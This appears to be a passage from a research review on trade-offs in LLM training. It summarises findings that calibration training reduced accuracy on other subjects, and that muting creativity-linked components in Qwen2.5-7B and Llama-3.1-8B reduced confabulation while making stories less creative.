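Training for calibration can also damage other abilities. Damani and colleagues trained some models on mathematics, and first trained one of them on 500 worked examples of how to analyse uncertainty. That model had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the examples. They suggest that the extra training made the model lose some of what it had learned before.

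Reducing confabulation may also make a model less creative. Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, looked for components that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, use when writing stories. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value and measured how much less creative the stories became. They then replaced the outputs of the ten most important components, again one at a time, while the models answered trivia and search-engine questions. For several of these components, accuracy rose much more than it typically did for 200 components chosen at random.

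They also compared two directions in the activations, one leading from plain stories to creative ones and the other from right answers to wrong ones. The two directions were similar, with a cosine of 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Pushing the activations towards creativity made stories more surprising and factual answers less accurate, and pushing them the other way had the opposite effects.

"Creativity" may be too broad a word for what the models lost. One of the two story tests scores how far each sentence departs in meaning from the one before, so it partly measures unpredictability. But moving away from the creative direction also hurt performance on two other tests, one of which asks for unusual uses of everyday objects.

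Muting a component adds no facts to a model, so the model had probably already stored most of the corrected answers. The intervention seems to have helped it select the right answer over other candidates, which suggests that the original errors were failures of recall. Muting should help little with facts the model never learned, such as an unfamiliar person's birthday.
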